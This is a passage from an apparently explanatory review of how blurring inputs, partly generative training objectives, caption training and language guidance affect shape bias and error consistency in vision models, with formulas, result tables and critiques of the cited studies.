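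In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on discriminative models without retraining them. Their main model was an OpenCLIP network, an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images. They either shrank each test image to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged it again, which imitates Imagen's input, or blurred it with a Gaussian filter of width 2.5 pixels.

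Besides shape bias, they measured *error consistency*, which is how far a model and a person make mistakes on the same images. Two observers who are usually right will often agree by chance, so the measure corrects for this. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$, the expected agreement is

$$p_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

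where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. For example, two observers with 72% accuracy would agree on 60% of images by chance. If they agree on 75%, their error consistency is 0.38.

| | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
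| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Shrinking the images closed 31 points of the 39-point gap between OpenCLIP's shape bias and Imagen's. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by only three points, so its higher shape bias didn't come from failing on most images. OpenCLIP, the discriminative network, also overtook Imagen on error consistency.

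Some of the gain in error consistency may come from the drop in accuracy. A person who is right on 72% of images and a model that is right on 95% must disagree on at least 23%, which limits their error consistency to about 0.24. A model with accuracy closer to the person's can score higher. Wolff and colleagues describe this trade-off and calculate that the highest possible error consistency on the benchmark, 0.67, requires an accuracy of 67%. But matching people's accuracy isn't enough, since Imagen's accuracy is also close to theirs and its error consistency is lower than the filtered OpenCLIP's.

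Shape bias rose with stronger filtering in almost all the models tested, including ResNets and vision transformers trained on labels. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 with a blur of width 3 pixels and no extra training, slightly above the 0.78 of the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues trained and tested with noise. The effect was especially strong in OpenCLIP models that divide the image into patches of 14 pixels instead of 32, perhaps because smaller patches lead a network to use finer detail.

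Wolff and colleagues also used gradient descent to search for the best filter, without assuming that it should blur. The search again produced a low-pass filter, with an error consistency of 0.38. That figure may be slightly too high because they fitted the filter to the same images and human answers that they used to evaluate it, but the result supports their choice of a blur.

They suggest that blurring works because it imitates human vision. People saw each test picture for 200 milliseconds, and they are relatively insensitive to fine detail in that time. When the researchers filtered images according to a published model of human sensitivity at 200 milliseconds, error consistency was 0.365, about the same as with the best blur. If this is right, the networks in the original comparison had access to detail that people could hardly see, and some of the difference in shape bias comes from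 the viewing conditions.

### What the filter leaves unexplained

Wolff and colleagues conclude that Imagen's low resolution is enough to explain its similarity to people. Their experiments show that low resolution can raise a discriminative network's shape bias to nearly Imagen's level. But they didn't change Imagen itself, so their experiments don't show that its shape bias would fall if it received more detail. Training and testing a version of Imagen on larger images would show whether it does.

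The shape bias of the other two generators is harder to explain this way. Stable Diffusion receives images 512 pixels across and Parti receives images 256 pixels across, both larger than OpenCLIP's 224, yet their shape biases are 93% and 92%. Both compress the image before modelling it, which might discard some texture. Noise might also reduce Stable Diffusion's use of fine detail. But Wolff and colleagues discuss only Imagen, so their results don't rule out an effect of the generative objective in the other two.

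OpenCLIP also isn't a typical classifier, because it learned from captions and from more than a thousand times as many images as ImageNet has. Its filtered shape bias of 0.96 therefore shows what a discriminative objective can achieve with that much data. The ResNet-101 is a better guide to ImageNet training, and its score of 0.80 is still at least 12 points below the generators' scores.

### One network between the two objectives

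Isolating the effect of the training objective requires changing the objective while keeping the images and architecture the same. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* using *joint energy-based models*, in which one network learns both the label and the image.

Adding the same amount to all of a classifier's scores $f_k(x)$ leaves its label probabilities unchanged. A joint energy-based model uses this unused freedom to represent how probable the image is:

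$$p(x)=\frac{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to one. Take two images and two classes:

| | Score for "dog" | Score for "clock" | Probability of "dog" | $\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.98 | 151 |
| Image 2 | 1 | −3 | 0.98 | 2.8 |

Cross-entropy is the same for both images because their label probabilities are the same. But under the generative formula, the first image is 55 times as probable as the second.

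Let $\mathcal L_D$ be the average of $\log p(y\mid x)$ over the training data, which is minus the cross-entropy, and let $\mathcal L_G$ be the average of $\log p(x)$. Training maximises

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal L_D\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal L_G\|}\,\mathcal L_G+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_D$$

With $\alpha=0$ the network is a pure classifier, and with $\alpha=1$ it learns only the probability of images. The ratio in front of $\mathcal L_G$ gives the two terms gradients of similar size. Without it, one gradient could be orders of magnitude larger than the other, so $\alpha$ would be a poor measure of the actual balance between the terms.

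Nobody can calculate $Z$, because it sums over every possible image, but training needs only its gradient. Writing $F(x)$ for $\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, the gradient of the generative term is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_G=\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta F(x)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\big[\nabla_\theta F(x)\big]$$

The first average covers real images and the second covers images drawn from the model's own distribution. Each update raises $F$ on real images and lowers it on the model's images, until the two kinds are hard to tell apart. To draw an image from the model, Chang Ortega and colleagues start from an earlier sample and take 20 steps of the form

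$$x_{s+1}=x_s+\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_xF(x_s)+\text{noise}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each step moves the image towards higher probability, and the noise keeps the samples varied.

Eleven networks were trained on ImageNet, one for each value of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. All had the same architecture, a wide ResNet without batch normalisation. On the cue-conflict pictures, shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$ and came close to 0.7 in the best mixed networks, well above AlexNet and an ordinary ResNet-50.

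Chang Ortega and colleagues treat the shape bias at $\alpha=1$ as unreliable and leave it out. That network never learned from labels. The formula for $p(x)$ adds up the scores of all the classes, so swapping the scores for "dog" and "clock" would leave $p(x)$ unchanged. Nothing in the training therefore makes the "dog" score respond to dogs. The experiment shows what happens when a classifier's objective becomes more generative, but not how a purely generative network would classify.

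They attribute the rise to the difference between the two terms. A local texture can be enough to predict a label, which improves $\mathcal L_D$, but $\mathcal L_G$ improves only if the network gives high probability to pictures that are coherent as a whole.

In a further test that supports this, they moved cue-conflict pictures towards higher probability with the same steps that generate samples, leaving the weights unchanged. For networks with $\alpha$ of at least 0.3, this increased the share of shape answers, and the altered pictures kept the overall shape while losing some of the fine texture. For the pure classifier, it made almost no difference. Wolff and colleagues' blur also changes only the picture, but here the network's own estimate of what is probable determines the change.

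### How far the controlled test goes

This is better evidence for an effect of the objective than the comparison of Imagen with a ResNet-50, because the images, labels and architecture stay the same. The size of the effect is harder to judge.

The ImageNet networks learned from compressed images instead of pixels. To reduce the compute needed for training, Chang Ortega and colleagues first passed every image through a pretrained autoencoder, a network that compresses images and can reconstruct them, which they kept fixed. All values of $\alpha$ share this step, so it can't by itself explain why shape bias rises with $\alpha$. But it may affect how high shape bias gets, and the effect of $\alpha$ might be different for networks trained on pixels. The researchers also trained a purely discriminative network on pixels and found essentially the same ImageNet accuracy as at $\alpha=0$, but the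 augmentation experiments showed that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal shape bias.

The networks with $\alpha$ of 0.7 or more took longer to converge and had up to five days of training instead of four. The extra training could also account for a little of the increase at the generative end.

Like adversarial training, the generative term uses the network's gradient with respect to its input to create new examples, then corrects the network's response to them. It might therefore raise shape bias partly by making the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, as well as by rewarding coherent pictures.

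A higher shape bias didn't always make the networks more like people. Chang Ortega and colleagues judged similarity on the cue-conflict test by accuracy and shape bias together, and found that the best value of $\alpha$ was around 0.5 or 0.6. They also ran five other comparisons with people, including which parts of an image people find informative and how people's answers vary on ambiguous images. In those comparisons, the best $\alpha$ ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8 and was never at either extreme.

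One of these comparisons shows that comparing generative and discriminative networks with different architectures can be misleading. An earlier study found that a generative network predicted people's judgments of how glossy a surface looks better than a supervised ResNet did, and its authors took this as support for generative learning. Among joint energy-based models with the same architecture, however, the purely discriminative network predicted the judgments better than the purely generative one. A mixture with $\alpha=0.5$ did better than both, and better than the two networks in the earlier study.

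The highest shape bias in the controlled test is well below the text-to-image generators' 92% to 99%, and not far above the 62% that Hermann and colleagues reached with augmentation, longer training and ordinary cross-entropy. A more generative objective therefore seems to be one way to raise shape bias, but it probably accounts for only part of the difference between Imagen and a ResNet-50.

### Captions, prompts and scale

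Training on captions might reduce texture bias even without a generative objective, because a caption may mention a cat on a chair but not the cat's breed. CLIP, which learns from captions, classifies an image by choosing the class whose text prompt best matches it.

Jaini and colleagues included CLIP in their comparison, along with ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights.

| Network | Training images | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on altered images (%) |
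|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million, with labels | 21 | 56 |
| ViT-L | 14 million, with labels | 42 | 73 |
| ViT-22B | 4 billion | 87 | 80 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 400 million, with captions | 57 | 71 |
| CLIP, one prompt per class | 400 million, with captions | 80 | 55 |

A network's shape bias depends partly on how its answer is obtained. The two CLIP rows come from the same network and the same test pictures, yet changing only the prompts moved shape bias by 23 points, as much as many of the changes to training in earlier experiments. Averaging 80 differently worded prompts makes CLIP more accurate but lowers its shape bias.

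This also affects the comparison with the generators. Jaini and colleagues gave the generators one prompt per class but used the 80-prompt version of CLIP as their standard baseline. With one prompt each, Parti leads CLIP by 12 points instead of 35.

No row in the table isolates the effect of captions, because the images differ as well. CLIP's 400 million images come from a different source than ImageNet's and show a wider range of things, which may change how well texture predicts the text. Liu and colleagues held the images fixed when they compared CLIP with DINO, but DINO learns without labels, so their comparison provides little evidence about how training on captions differs from training on class labels.

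ViT-22B is a discriminative network with a shape bias of 87%, close to Parti's, so a generative objective isn't necessary for a strong preference for shape. The effect of scale is also hard to isolate, because ViT-22B differs from ViT-L in its training images as well as its size. A larger network trained on more images doesn't always have a much higher shape bias. The OpenCLIP network that Wolff and colleagues tested is larger than CLIP and learned from about five times as many images, yet with 80 prompts its shape bias was 60%, only three points higher than CLIP's.

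Jaini and colleagues also tested two versions of CapPa, a network trained to write captions for nine billion images. Both had a higher shape bias than most discriminative models and a lower one than the text-to-image generators. They class CapPa as generative and suggest that generative modelling may help with shape bias in general. But CapPa generates text by learning the probability of a caption given an image, which is the same kind of objective as a classifier's, with a longer and more detailed target. Captions or scale could therefore explain its shape bias at least as well as modelling images could. This comparison didn't hold the training data fixed either.

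### Adding language to ordinary labels

Language can influence training without new images. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the same images and labels as an ordinary baseline. They used two methods to add information from a language model whose weights stayed fixed.

*Explicit guidance* adds a term to the loss. The language model turns a written description of each class into a vector. For a batch of $N$ images, $S_l$ is the table of similarities between the descriptions of their classes, and $S_v$ is the table of similarities between the network's representations of the images. Training minimises

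$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{N^2}\,\|S_v-S_l\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term. If the descriptions of a cat and a dog are more alike than those of a cat and a lorry, the network has to represent the images accordingly. Cross-entropy alone contains no such information, because it treats every wrong class as equally wrong.

*Implicit guidance* changes the architecture but not the loss. It places a block from the language model between the image network and the final classifier, so the image network has to learn features that are useful after passing through that block.

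Gowda and colleagues tested the networks on cue-conflict pictures made from Tiny ImageNet. The baseline mostly followed texture. Both kinds of guidance shifted the networks markedly towards shape and made them more accurate on stylised images. The images and labels were the same, so different photographs can't explain the shift. But the language model had learned from a large amount of text, so the guided networks received information from outside the data set. As with the event-camera teacher, this makes it hard to say whether the guidance changed the objective or the data.

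It is less clear whether the meaning of the language matters. Gowda and colleagues examined this with networks that had to predict gender from photographs of faces, where hair colour was a misleading cue.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.3 |
| Explicit guidance, language model with random weights | 67.3 |
| Explicit guidance, shuffled descriptions | 68.9 |
| Explicit guidance, class names only | 70.0 |
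| Explicit guidance, full descriptions | 72.1 |
| Implicit guidance, random language block | 57.4 |
| Implicit guidance, language block with shuffled weights | 70.9 |
| Implicit guidance, intact language block | 75.9 |

They conclude that explicit guidance helps because of the meaning of the descriptions, and not just because the extra term has a regularising effect. On this task, the gains seem to come from both. Shuffled descriptions gave about 70% of the improvement, and a language block with shuffled weights gave about two thirds. The task also has only two classes, and swapping their descriptions leaves the similarity between the two unchanged. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, shuffled descriptions made the network worse than the baseline, which fits their conclusion better.

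These checks measured reliance on hair colour, and Gowda and colleagues didn't repeat them on the cue-conflict pictures. The shift towards shape could therefore come from what the descriptions mean or from the added constraint itself. The networks trained with implicit guidance also used AdamW, while the baseline used stochastic gradient descent. Switching the baseline to AdamW lowered its accuracy on the face photographs, so the optimiser doesn't explain the gain there, but it might still affect how much a network relies on shape or texture.
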